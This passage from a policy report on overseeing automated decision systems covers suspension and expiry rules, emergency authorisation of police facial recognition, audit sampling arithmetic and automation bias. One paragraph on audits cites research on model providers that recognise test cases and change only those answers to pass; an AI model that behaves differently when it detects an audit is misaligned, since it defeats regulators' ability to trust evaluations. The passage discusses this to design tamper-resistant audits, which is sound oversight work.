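**Automatic or discretionary suspension.** The DMV took six days to act after the Route 101 incident. An automatic rule could have been faster, for example by suspending freeway driving as soon as a second car entered a closure within 30 days. Such a rule wouldn't depend on an official's willingness to act, and a company couldn't lobby to avoid the suspension. But a car that clipped a misplaced cone would trigger the same suspension as a dangerous incursion. A sensible compromise is an automatic pause that ends after perhaps ten days unless the regulator extends it.

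Automatic suspension also gives an operator a reason to hide incidents. If its own reports trigger the suspension, each one could cost it a week's revenue. The trigger should rely where possible on reports from people outside the company, such as highway patrol officers for cars or pharmacists for prescriptions.

Some systems become difficult to suspend because people depend on them. If a regulator suspended a system that renews 20,000 prescriptions a day, doctors would have to find 1,000 extra hours every day to do the work, and patients would run out of medicine if the doctors couldn't. The approval should therefore require a fallback to be in place before the system reaches that scale. For example, pharmacists might have standing permission to supply an extra week of tablets, which would give the operator time to bring in doctors for the most urgent cases.

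**Expiry dates.** An expiry date requires the operator to show that the system still deserves approval, rather than requiring the regulator to prove that it has become unsafe. Doctronic's agreement in Utah lasted a year, but calendar time is a poor measure for a system whose volume can change quickly. An approval for 12 months or one million prescription renewals, whichever came first, would last a small clinic the full year but would expire after 50 days for an operator handling 20,000 renewals a day. The regulator also has to decide what happens if it hasn't finished its review when an approval expires. A brief extension at the existing volume would keep patients supplied without letting the operator expand on the basis of old evidence.

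**Conditions for reinstatement.** California's restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). It is hard to judge when a company has done so, especially since safety problems had already halted Waymo's freeway rides once earlier in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Knight had also fixed the immediate cause of its first loss and then suffered a far larger one from a different fault. An operator seeking reinstatement should have to explain why its earlier fix failed and test for related faults.

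The amount of testing depends on how rare the error has to be. To show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one in every 1,000 construction closures it meets, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake. It can't collect these with driverless cars on California's freeways while they are barred there. Simulations and closed tracks could supply many of them, and California has a separate permit for testing with a safety driver, who could brake before the car reached the workers. If the results were good, the DMV could reopen freeways in stages and allow night driving last, because road crews often work at night and are harder for drivers to see then.

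## Acting first in an emergency and seeking approval afterwards

Some laws require approval for each use of a system, even when there is no time to get it first. Rules for retrospective authorisation must then specify who may declare an emergency, what they may start, how soon they must request approval, who decides, and what they must undo if it is refused. If a refusal has no consequences, people have little reason to wait for approval even when they could.

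### Live facial recognition by police

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places. This usually means comparing the faces of people who pass a camera with stored photographs, fast enough for officers to act while the person is still nearby. Member states may allow three exceptions, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls narrow:

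- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- finding someone suspected of a listed serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

Normally, police must get authorisation before each use from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, the court or authority must find the use necessary and proportionate, and limit its duration, area and targets to what is strictly necessary. Police must also have assessed the system's effect on fundamental rights and registered it in an EU database.

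In a justified emergency, police may start using the system without authorisation, but they must request it without undue delay and within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete all the data, results and outputs. *Recital 35*, in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, adds that police should keep urgent use to the absolute minimum and explain why they could not ask earlier.

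Registration can also wait in an emergency, but Article 5 makes no such exception for the rights assessment. Douwe Korff, a professor of international law, saw a possible loophole, according to Biometric Update. He argued that systems tested in regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials, need neither an assessment nor registration, and that police might then use them in an emergency.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change these rules. The changes to Article 5 in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) concern AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

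Sweden has allowed police to use the exceptions since 1 July 2026. Its statute, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande ändamål* (2026), sets out each step:

| Step | Swedish rule |
|---|---|
| Declaring the emergency | Police decide that waiting would be dangerous, and record their reasons |
| What may begin | A search for one particular person, for a purpose the law lists |
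| Deadline for the request | Without unnecessary delay, and within 24 hours of the start |
| Who decides | A prosecutor if the aim is to prevent or detect crime or enforce a sentence; a court if it is to investigate or prosecute |
| After a refusal | Police stop immediately and delete the data |

The law requires a rights assessment before police use any system for the first time, even in urgent cases, which should close most of Korff's loophole. If police find the person they are looking for within three hours and switch the system off, they must still report the search, and the prosecutor or court must decide whether there were grounds for it. Without that rule, the shortest searches might escape review.

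Speed was one reason for giving some decisions to prosecutors. According to *Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid*, a report by the Swedish parliament's justice committee (Justitieutskottet), the government noted that prosecutors are on call to make quick decisions and that ordinary courts rarely deal with intelligence work. In *Promemorian (Ds 2025:7) Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid*, the prosecution service (Åklagarmyndigheten) explained that it wanted to decide every request itself. Parliament was right to have courts decide requests in investigations, because there the prosecutor is the one applying.

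The 24-hour limit applies only to the request for approval. Article 5 sets no deadline for the answer, and Swedish law requires only a prompt answer, so a search can run for more than a day before anyone outside the police has approved it.

### A refusal at hour 30

Suppose Swedish police start an urgent search at a railway station:

| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | An anonymous caller warns that a man will stab his former partner at the station. Police load his photograph and start the system |
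| 3 | The system flags a passenger. Officers search him in front of his colleagues, then see from his identity card that he is someone else |
| 9 | The system finds the right man as he enters a meeting of recovering alcoholics. Officers later lose sight of him |
| 23 | Police apply to a prosecutor |
| 30 | The prosecutor refuses because the call gave no concrete sign of an imminent attack. Police stop the search and delete the data |

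If 2,000 people an hour pass the cameras, the system checks 60,000 faces in 30 hours. With one false match in every 10,000 faces, it will wrongly flag about six people.

Police met the 24-hour deadline, but they would struggle to show that they had applied without undue delay, since a prosecutor was on call all night. If they had applied after an hour and waited the same seven hours for an answer, the search would have ended at hour 8, after the system had checked 16,000 faces, and the officers would not have learned about the meeting. The passenger would still have been searched at hour 3, so even a quick review cannot replace careful checking by the officers on the spot. Article 5 forbids basing any decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output, which should stop police from arresting someone on a match alone.

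The requirement to delete data after a refusal covers less than it seems to. *Recital 35 Authorisation obligation*, on ai-act-law.eu, applies it to data that the system acquired directly and to the system's results and outputs, but exempts input that police acquired legally under another law. The Swedish government argued for the technology on the grounds that it only processes camera material that is already available. On that view, the station's ordinary recordings could survive the refusal, and an officer who remembers hour 9 would know which minute to watch.

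Deleting the data does not make the officers forget where the man was going, or the passenger's colleagues forget the search. It also does nothing for people who avoided the station because of the cameras, since they left no data to delete. The AI Act's *Recital 32* warns that live identification can discourage people from exercising their freedom of assembly, and that its immediate effects leave little opportunity for checks or corrections.

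Deletion might even harm the passenger by destroying the image and match score he needs to prove the mistake. A better rule would have the data protection authority keep a sealed copy for anyone who wanted to complain. The EU would have to amend Article 5 to allow this, because it requires immediate deletion of all the data. Until then, the written record that Swedish police must keep of an urgent search should list every person they stopped.

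Neither man would have a right to be notified under the Swedish law. That right belongs to people whom police identify or locate for an investigation or prosecution, and this search aimed to prevent a crime. The prosecution service had opposed notifying anyone. A refused search should lead to notice in preventive cases too, once notifying people no longer puts anyone at risk. Otherwise, the man at the meeting may never learn that police tracked him.

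### Using a system before its assessment

Article 46 covers emergencies in which the system itself hasn't been approved. Before anyone sells a high-risk AI system or puts it into use, it normally needs a conformity assessment to check whether it meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Recital 130*, an exception is allowed because rapid access to new technology may be crucial for health, safety or the environment.

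For exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life, a national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale, can authorise a particular system for a limited period while the assessment continues. In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities may start using the system without authorisation, but they must request it during or after the use, without undue delay.

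Suppose a civil protection agency uses an unassessed system during a flood to decide which callers get a rescue boat first. The agency starts using it on Monday and applies for approval on Wednesday, and the authority refuses on Friday. The agency must then stop using the system immediately and discard its results and outputs. But boats have already gone out in the system's order, and discarding the outputs cannot undo the wait for the callers at the bottom of the list.

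Article 46 is looser than Article 5 because it sets no fixed deadline for the request, and its deletion rule mentions results and outputs but not input data. But it is stricter than it first appears, because the authority may authorise a system only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements. The exception therefore waives completion of the procedure but not the standards. An authority might have two days to reach a conclusion that the full assessment would take months to support.

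After authorising the system, the authority must inform the European Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within 15 days, the authorisation counts as justified. If one objects, the Commission decides. This review could stop a country from keeping an unassessed system in use for months, but it would come too late to affect the system's use during most floods.

The 2026 amendments left Article 46 unchanged but postponed the requirements that the assessment is meant to check. These requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the Act's listed high-risk uses, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Until then, there is little to seek an exemption from, so there is no useful record yet of how Article 46 works in practice. For medical devices and some other products, the exemptions in existing product law apply instead.

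### Emergency surveillance in the United States and Britain

Intelligence agencies have worked under similar rules for much longer. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 normally requires an order from a special court before the government can monitor a suspected foreign agent's communications inside the country. In an emergency, the Attorney General can approve the surveillance and must tell a judge at the time. The government then has to file a full application. (Section 702, a later part of the law, relies on annual certifications instead of individual orders.)

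Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 normally requires a judge, called a Judicial Commissioner, to approve a minister's decision to issue a warrant. An urgent warrant can take effect before the judge approves it.

| Law | Deadline | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Police request authorisation within 24 hours | Police stop and delete the data |
| FISA, as amended in 2008 | Government applies within seven days | Surveillance ends, and the government generally cannot use or share what it learned |
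| Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | Judge decides by the third working day after the warrant | Warrant ends, and the judge can order the material destroyed or restrict its use |

The British deadline applies to the judge, who has until the end of Wednesday to decide on a warrant issued on a Friday. Under FISA, emergency surveillance must end after seven days unless the court has granted an order. Article 5 has the shortest deadline for requesting approval, but it doesn't automatically end a search that no one has approved. A sensible design would do both, requiring police to apply within 24 hours and ending the search automatically at 48 hours unless someone had approved it.

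FISA is also clearer about evidence. It bans use of the material unless the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury and the Attorney General approves. Neither Article 5 nor the Swedish statute settles whether a court could consider a knife that officers found through a match if a prosecutor later refused the search. If a court could, police would have much less to lose from a refusal.

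Refusals are uncommon in both countries. In 2018, the US court dealt with 1,318 applications, ordinary and emergency combined. It refused 30 entirely and 42 in part, and modified another 261. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's annual reports have also recorded few refusals.

### Emergency approval of a medicine

The FDA can authorise a category of emergency use before it starts. Once the US health secretary has declared that circumstances justify emergency use, the agency may issue an emergency use authorisation for an unapproved product or for a new use of an approved one. The evidence must show that the product may be effective, a lower standard than ordinary approval requires. The known and potential benefits must outweigh the known and potential risks, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative. Doctors can then treat every patient who fits the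 terms without seeking approval for each one.

On 28 March 2020, the FDA authorised two malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, for some hospital patients with COVID-19. The evidence was thin, mainly laboratory results and limited reports from patients. The authorisation covered only drugs from the national stockpile and only patients for whom a clinical trial was not available or feasible, and it required hospitals to report serious side effects. The agency revoked it on 15 June. By then, a large randomised trial had found no benefit, and there had been reports of serious heart problems.

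The facts that justify an urgent police search should exist when the search starts, and only the permission comes later. A medicine authorized for emergency use is permitted before much of the evidence exists, so the conditions have to ensure that someone collects it. Reserving the malaria drugs for patients outside trials helped with this, because it left other patients free to join the studies that could show whether the drugs worked.

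A regulator could use the same approach for prescription renewals. If a hurricane closed a region's clinics, the regulator could accept blood tests up to 18 months old, instead of 12, for 30 days and only for listed lower-risk drugs. The operator would have to report hospital admissions each week among patients whose prescriptions were renewed this way, and the regulator could end the exception as soon as admissions looked too high.

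### When the exception becomes routine

Critics of emergency powers expect them to become routine. Biometric Update reported that while the European Parliament was still negotiating the AI Act, the campaign group CDT Europe warned that without resistance, police facial recognition would "effectively become the rule and not the exception". A related worry is that approval after the fact becomes a formality, because refusing it means telling colleagues that they have already broken the law.

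There is good evidence that these powers tend to grow. In 1978, Congress gave the US government 24 hours to apply for a court order after starting emergency surveillance. It extended the deadline to 72 hours in 2001 and to seven days in 2008. The American public health emergency for COVID-19 ended in May 2023, but the separate declaration that allows emergency authorisations continued. In Europe, Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition* describes Sweden as one of a growing number of countries to permit the technology. Congress may have extended the surveillance deadlines because a rushed application could give the judge less information, but longer deadlines also leave people under surveillance for longer without a court order.

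Approval rates are weaker evidence than either side tends to assume. In 2018, the US court refused only about 2% of applications outright, but it refused or changed a quarter of them at least in part, so its review is hard to describe as a formality. A low refusal rate also doesn't show that the requests were sound. Judges would refuse 2% of requests if 2% were unjustified and they caught them all, but also if a fifth were unjustified and they caught only one in ten of those.

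Hindsight makes it harder to judge fairly whether an emergency action was justified. A prosecutor who knows that an urgent search found a kidnapped child will be reluctant to rule that police had no grounds for it, and one who knows that it found nothing may judge them too harshly. The ruling should rest on what police knew when they acted. Police could submit the reasons they recorded at the time and withhold the results until the prosecutor has ruled.

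The share of searches that begin as emergencies is a better measure than the approval rate of whether the exception has become routine. Suppose a police force carries out 200 searches a year, of which 10 are urgent in the first year and 120 in the third. Prosecutors might approve 95% in both years, yet most searches in the third year would start without permission. Counting renewals is useful for the same reason. A Swedish permit lasts at most a month, and if many searches reach a fourth permit, police are probably using the system for general monitoring.

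Europe will soon have some of these figures. Police must notify national authorities of each use, and the authorities must report to the Commission every year, according to the European Commission's *Recital 36*. Article 5 requires the reports to include the number of decisions on requests and their results, but not a separate count of urgent cases. Sweden will be able to produce one, because rules in Svensk författningssamling (2026) require the notification to state whether police started without a permit. Its first annual figures can cover only six months. Parliament also rejected opposition motions for a time limit on the law and an evaluation of it, so it has no fixed date by which it must consider the figures.

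Planning can make most exceptions unnecessary, which is the best reply to the critics. Police can't predict when a child will be abducted, but they know roughly what they will need when it happens. They could agree with prosecutors in advance on a standard request, a maximum search area and a 12-hour limit. If the prosecutor on call can then answer in 20 minutes, police will seldom be able to argue that waiting was too dangerous. Article 5 requires a decision on each use, so such a plan could speed up approval but not replace it. Where the law allows batch pre-approval, the regulator could add the whole class of cases to an approved category.

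This reply has a limit, because a category wide enough to cover every emergency would remove the review that the exception only delays. Under a standing approval for "threats to life", the anonymous call about the railway station would have been enough to start the search, and no prosecutor would have had the chance to refuse it. Before granting a standing approval, a regulator should therefore wait until reviewers have upheld perhaps 20 similar emergency uses and can state what those cases had in common precisely enough for someone else to check.

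## Auditing outputs after they have taken effect

Operating limits will stop an approved system that fails suddenly, but an error rate that rises from 0.5% to 1.5% over several months may never trigger them. The regulator needs audits to notice such a change and to decide whether the system should keep its approval.

### The audit procedure

Take the earlier example of an operator that renews 20,000 prescriptions a day, of which auditors examine 400. The work could go as follows:

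1. Every night, the operator sends the day's log to an independent custodian, who computes a digital fingerprint of it. Any later change to a record would change the fingerprint.
2. The regulator draws 400 renewals at random from the sealed log, along with some requests that the system referred to a doctor.
3. The auditors wait 30 days, so that any harm has time to appear in the patient's record.
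4. A clinician who doesn't work for the operator reads what was known at the time of the request and decides whether to renew, without being told what the system did. Only then does the clinician look at what happened to the patient.
5. If the renewal was wrong, the operator contacts the patient and searches the log for other patients affected by the same fault.
6. A rule in the approval determines what a given number of errors means for the category, including when it leads to suspension.

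The custodian has to seal the log before the regulator draws the sample. Otherwise, the operator could learn which 400 records would be read and alter them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) analyses a similar problem, in which an auditor sends test cases to a live model to check whether it treats two groups of people differently. A provider that recognises the test cases can change its answers to only those cases. If the auditor hides them in a much larger pool, the provider has to change answers across the whole pool to be confident of passing.

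Utah's agreement with Doctronic is weaker on this point. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the company to log every decision point, but the company draws the sample for its own monthly reports.

The regulator includes referrals because a clinician who saw only renewals would know what the system had decided in every case. Reviewing referrals also helps find patients whom the system wrongly turned away.

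How long to wait before an audit depends on how long harm takes to appear. A cardholder may not notice a fraudulent payment for weeks, so an auditor who checks the approval after two days will count it as correct. But the evidence gets older with every extra week. One solution is to audit some outputs after two days, to find mistakes that are visible in the record, and others after 60 days, to find harm. The regulator should fix both delays in advance, since an operator that could choose the date would prefer to be audited before complaints arrived.

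Each error found in a 2% sample corresponds to about 50 errors among all the outputs. If the operator corrects only the prescription that the auditor read, about 49 other patients may still have a wrong prescription.

### How many outputs to audit

If auditors examine a random fraction f of the outputs and m of the outputs are faulty, the chance that they see at least one faulty output is

1 − (1 − f)^m

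With a 10% sample, the top of the range for the last phase of Utah's pilot, auditors have a 65% chance of seeing at least one of 10 faulty outputs. The chance reaches 95% only when there are 29 faulty outputs. With a 2% sample, the chance of seeing at least one of 10 falls to 18%, and it reaches 95% only when there are 149. A small audit will therefore usually miss a fault that affects ten patients on one afternoon, but audits are better at finding faults that persist.

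Estimating an error rate is a different task, and for that the number of audits matters far more than the percentage. Here is what a 10% sample would show for two operators if the auditors found no errors in a month:

| Outputs a month | Audits | Highest plausible error rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 14% |
| 600,000 | 60,000 | 0.005% |

About 300 audits that find no errors are enough to show that an operator's error rate is below 1%, whatever the operator's size. The second operator has paid for 3,000 hours of review, far more than it needed to show this. The first operator has shown very little about its error rate, and it would take six weeks to produce 300 renewals, even if auditors read every one. Several small clinics could pool their audits if they used the same version of the software on similar patients.

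A rule that allowed no errors would fail many good systems. Showing an error rate below 1% takes 473 audits if the sample contains one error and 628 if it contains two. The regulator should set the sample size and the permitted number of errors beforehand, because an operator that could keep adding audits until it passed would have many chances to pass by luck.

### When to oversample

Suppose 200 of the day's 20,000 renewals are for blood thinners, where a mistake can cause a fatal bleed. A random sample of 400 renewals would include about four of them. Auditors would learn much more by examining 100 of the blood thinner renewals and 300 of the others.

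Auditors then have to weight the results. Each audited blood-thinner renewal represents two renewals, and each of the others represents 66. If auditors find five errors among the blood thinners and three among the rest, the estimated total is 5 × 2 + 3 × 66 = 208 errors, or about 1% of renewals. Dividing eight errors by 400 audits would give 2%, about twice the weighted estimate. The estimated error rate for blood thinners alone is 5%, and a regulator might well remove them from the category for that reason.

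Oversampling is worthwhile when a type of case is rare but dangerous, when its inputs are unusual, or when the software has just changed. Regulators should also oversample large payments if they care about the money lost as well as the number of mistakes. In one set of card payments discussed below, fraud's share of automatically approved payments was about three times as large by value as by number.

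Auditors should always draw part of the sample at random from the whole category, because they can only target problems they have thought of. They should investigate complaints too, but exclude them from the estimated error rate. People complain when something has gone wrong, so including complaints would inflate the estimate.

### Deng's framework for ageing evidence

All of these calculations estimate the error rate of outputs that have already taken effect, but the regulator wants to know the error rate of the outputs it is authorising now. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, worked out what an organisation has to assume to infer the current rate from the past one.

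In this setting, a bank or payment company uses a model to give every transaction a fraud score from 0 to 1. The system approves transactions that score below a lower cut-off, blocks those that score above an upper one, and sends the rest to an analyst for review. The company sets one limit on the share of fraud among automatic approvals and another on the share of legitimate transactions among automatic blocks.

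To check these limits, the company audits a random share of the automated decisions. It learns the true answer, or label, only later, for example when a customer disputes a charge or an investigator closes a case. When it sets the cut-offs for a new period, it can use only the labels that have arrived by then.

Past audits can't guarantee a limit on fraud among today's payments. Suppose the company approves 1,000 payments today and won't know for six weeks which were fraudulent. The past audits and today's scores could be identical whether none of the payments is fraudulent or all of them are, so the company would have to make the same decision in either case. If all of them were fraudulent, it would break any promise to keep fraud below a limit short of 100%. Collecting more audits wouldn't help, because they would all concern earlier payments.

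The second version is extreme, but milder ones happen whenever criminals find a way to make stolen cards look safe to the model. The proof leaves one way out, which is to assume something about how fast the risk can change. Deng therefore has the company declare an allowance, L, for how much the risk could rise in each period. It authorises a region only if

U + L × A ≤ α

Here U is the highest error rate that the audits leave plausible, A is the average evidence age and α is the limit.

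**How old evidence raises the number of audits.** Suppose the limit is 1% and the regulator assumes that risk can rise by at most 0.1 percentage points a week. If the evidence is six weeks old, the allowance uses up 0.6 points, so the audits have to show that the past rate was below 0.4%. With no errors, that takes

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.004) ≈ 748 audits

| Average evidence age | Past error rate must be below | Clean audits needed |
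|---|---|---|
| 0 weeks | 1.0% | 299 |
| 3 weeks | 0.7% | 427 |
| 6 weeks | 0.4% | 748 |
| 9 weeks | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 10 weeks | 0% | No number is enough |

An operator with too few audits might add older ones, but adding too many can raise the total. Suppose auditors examine 200 outputs a week, find no errors, and get each label after four weeks. Using only the latest week of labels gives a total of 1.9%, which fails because 200 audits are too few. Pooling five weeks gives 1,000 audits with an average age of six weeks and a total of 0.9%, which passes. Pooling 12 weeks gives 2,400 audits, but their average age is nine and a half weeks and the total is 1.07%, which fails. The operator must choose the number of weeks before it sees the errors, so that it can't pick whichever period makes the system look best.

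**Audits that contain errors.** For k errors in n audits, Deng sets U to the value of p above q = k/n that satisfies

n × [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))] = ln(1/δ)

where δ is the accepted chance of wrongly passing a region. If there are no errors, this reduces to the formula for a clean run, 1 − δ^(1/n).

The method tests up to 40 possible cut-offs for each action, and repeats the tests every period. If each test had a 5% chance of passing an unsafe region, one would probably do so before long. Deng therefore divides the 5% among all the tests. With 40 cut-offs for each of the two actions, each test in the first period gets about 0.04%, which raises the number of clean audits required from 748 to 1,965. The share shrinks in later periods. A regulator that tests one fixed category once can use the 748 figure.

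The company uses the highest approval cut-off and the lowest blocking cut-off that pass the tests. If no cut-off passes for an action, the company switches off that action and sends the cases to analysts. If the approval and blocking regions overlap, it keeps automatic approval and switches off automatic blocking. It counts audits of automated decisions and ordinary reviews together because the same analysts do both.

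Deng's example is the record for one day of online payments. The company had labels for 6,643 audits with an average age of about 15 days, and 85 of them (1.28%) were errors. The upper bound on the error rate was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit, so the system could approve payments with scores up to 0.0373, but no cut-off for blocking passed. The system approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments. Analysts decided the other 490 and audited 308 of the approvals, for a total of 798 reviews. Of the system's approvals, 41 (1.48%) turned out to be fraudulent.

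That day's authorisation assumed that risk would not rise at all. Dividing the spare 0.094 points by 15 days shows that the cut-off would have failed if the company had allowed for a rise of even 0.007 points a day. This calculation gives a regulator a specific rate to debate instead of an abstract allowance. An expert may not know how fast fraud will rise, but can probably judge whether to bet on it rising by less than 0.007 points a day.

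### Choosing the allowance

The framework depends heavily on L, which cannot be determined from the data. Deng tried to estimate past changes in risk from the audits in each dataset, but the audits were so sparse that the typical upper estimates were 8 to 16 times the limit on fraud itself.

If the declared allowance is too low, the true risk can exceed the limit by the shortfall multiplied by the evidence age. In the six-week example, if risk rises by 0.2 points a week instead of the declared 0.1, it could reach 1.6%. Deng also simulated regions whose current risk was 5% above the limit. With the correct allowance, the method wrongly authorised them at most about 4% of the time. The rate reached 61% with half the correct allowance and almost 100% with none.

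Too much caution also keeps safe regions from being authorised. When the declared allowance was one and a half times the true one, the average chance of authorising a safe region fell from 29.5% to 1.2%. An operator will want a low L, so the regulator should set it before anyone sees the audit results.

### Results on three datasets

Deng tested the framework on public records of online payments, European card payments and bitcoin transactions, training the model on earlier transactions and testing it on later ones. In the main runs, labels arrived after three periods, which were days for the online payments, hours for the card payments and the dataset's own time steps for bitcoin. With no allowance for rising risk, the averages were:

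| Dataset | Audit rate | Limit on fraud among approvals | Decisions automated | Review workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 10% | 2% | 84.4% | 24.1% |
| Card payments (ULB-Worldline) | 20% | 0.1% | 67.4% | 46.0% |
| Bitcoin transactions (Elliptic++) | 30% | 2% | 81.3% | 43.1% |

The last two columns add up to more than 100% because people audit some of the automated decisions. On average, fraud among the approvals stayed below the limit in all three datasets, though only narrowly for bitcoin, at 1.93%.

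These audits were simulated. The datasets already record which transactions were fraudulent, and the program revealed those labels for a random selection after a set delay. No analyst took part, so the results don't account for fatigue, mistakes or disagreements between analysts. The results show that the arithmetic can work on realistic transactions, but not that a bank would save money.

The assumption that risk does not rise is also generous. When Deng allowed for fraud to rise by 0.02 percentage points a day, automation of online payments fell from 84.4% to 53.0%. At 0.05 points a day, it fell to 5.4%. Allowing for a rise of a tenth of the limit in each period ended automation in all three datasets. The same allowance barely affected a fourth dataset of synthetic bank account applications, where automation stayed above 99%, although Deng had predicted it would fall to zero. In that test,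 the evidence was recent enough and the error rate low enough to stay within the limit even with the allowance added. A regulator therefore can't take a rate of change from another field and expect it to have the same effect.

A simpler policy, which set its cut-offs once from earlier audits, automated 88.6% of card payments with a review workload of only 29.1%, and fraud among its approvals stayed well below the limit. The extra work in Deng's method helps only if the risk changes enough to make the old cut-offs unsafe.

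**Too little and too much auditing.** In a separate comparison of audit rates for online payments, the total review workload was lowest at 10%:

| Audit rate | Review workload |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

At a 5% audit rate, the company has too little evidence to justify a wide approval region, so analysts must decide more payments themselves. At 20% or 30%, it has more than enough evidence, and analysts spend their time rechecking decisions that were nearly all correct. The best rate depends on volume and the limit. Low audit rates sent nearly all the card payments to analysts, because a limit of 0.1% takes far more evidence to satisfy than one of 2%.

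Slow labels limit automation further. With 10% of card payments audited, the system could automate some decisions in about 25% of periods if labels arrived immediately, but in only 3% if they took seven hours.

A company also can't staff only for the average workload. Analysts typically had to review about 35% of card payments, but in at least 5% of periods they had to review all of them. With only enough staff to review half the payments, the company would have run short in about 41% of periods.

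### Backlogs

Suppose auditors can read 350 cases a day but the regulator selects 400. After a year, 18,250 cases are waiting, and a new one waits an extra 52 days. If risk could rise by 0.1 percentage points a week, that delay alone would use up about three-quarters of a 1% limit.

Medicare Advantage, through which private plans insure 35 million Americans, has a far worse backlog. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) pays plans more for sicker members, based on diagnoses they submit. CMS acknowledges that plans have an incentive to report too many illnesses, but it checks the diagnoses only after paying, by auditing medical records.

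CMS (2025) said it was several years behind on its audits. Its last significant recovery of overpayments followed an audit of payments for 2007. GAO's *Program Integrity* (2026), a report by the audit office of Congress, found that CMS did not begin auditing 2018 payments until November 2024. CMS then promised to finish auditing payments for 2018 to 2024 by early 2026, but missed that date. Under the schedule in the report, CMS will not start the last of its audits of 2022 payments until January 2027.

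Records become harder to find as they age. Health plans told GAO that many of the doctors who held them had moved, merged their practices or gone out of business. Meanwhile, the payments continue, and CMS estimated that $23.7 billion, or about 6%, of its Medicare Advantage payments in fiscal year 2025 were improper. A missing signature can make a payment improper, so not all of that is fraud or even overpayment.

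CMS officials argue that the prospect of an audit encourages plans to return overpayments voluntarily. That may be true, but the improper share of payments has stayed at about 6% since 2023, and GAO took this as a sign that the agency's measures weren't working. CMS has shortened its audits from 18 months to about 12, and its parent department says it is now using AI and hiring more staff to review records.

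A regulator of automated decisions can avoid this by counting only completed audits as evidence. If the auditors fall behind, the evidence gets older and the approved category shrinks until they catch up. This gives the operator a good reason, which Medicare Advantage plans lack, to pay for enough auditors.

### Samples chosen by the operator

After the 2004 presidential election, Ohio counties had to recount a random sample of at least 3% of their ballots by hand and by machine. According to The Vindicator's *Election workers found guilty of rigging recount in 2004*, a county could recount the rest by machine if the two counts matched, but had to count every ballot by hand if two random samples showed differences.

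In the county that includes Cleveland, prosecutors accused two election workers of choosing the sample in advance. *Ohio poll workers convicted* (Los Angeles Times) reported the allegation that the two workers had spent three days behind closed doors trying to find ballots that would match. A jury convicted both in January 2007, but the Election Law @ Moritz case record, *State v. Maiden* (2007), lists another trial date in November. *Elections board workers take plea deal* (Turner, 2007) reported that the two instead pleaded no contest and accepted probation without admitting wrongdoing.

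The prosecutor never claimed that anyone had changed the election result. The alleged motive was to avoid a long and expensive hand count, and an operator facing a costly full audit would have the same motive even if it believed its system was sound. The rule strengthened this temptation, because a mismatch would have multiplied the county's work by about 30. A regulator can reduce the temptation by requiring a second, larger sample after a bad one instead of a full audit, but it is safer to keep the operator out of the selection altogether.

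### Errors nobody reports

Some regimes rely on incident reports instead of random audits, but these reports can miss many harmful events. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), found that staff often didn't regard an event as harm, or said that recording it was not standard practice. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did record. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* lists a finding that nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused a major injury and a hospital stay.

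The share of harm that people report can also change. According to TechTarget, hospitals missed 86% of harm events in a study published in 2012 and 49% in the latest study, which covered October 2018. At those rates, a hospital with the same amount of harm in both periods would have recorded more than three times as many events in the second, and a regulator who looked only at reports might have concluded that it had become much more dangerous.

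Random audits can catch problems that no one has noticed, but only if those problems appear in records the auditors can see. If a patient faints from a wrong dose and goes to a hospital that doesn't share data with the operator, the renewal will look ordinary in the operator's log. Auditors therefore need hospital and death records as well as the log.

### Reviewers who see the system's answer first

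An auditor who sees the system's answer first may simply agree with it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

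Training doesn't eliminate automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Those given sound advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given advice with planted errors in half the cases scored 73.3%.

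Other studies found a weaker effect. In an experiment with pathologists, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that automation bias occurred at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make it more common but seemed to make its effects worse, which matters for auditors working through a backlog. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers were better at overturning a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI than from a person. The size of the bias evidently depends on the task and on how much people trust the system, so a regulator can't correct for it with a standard figure.

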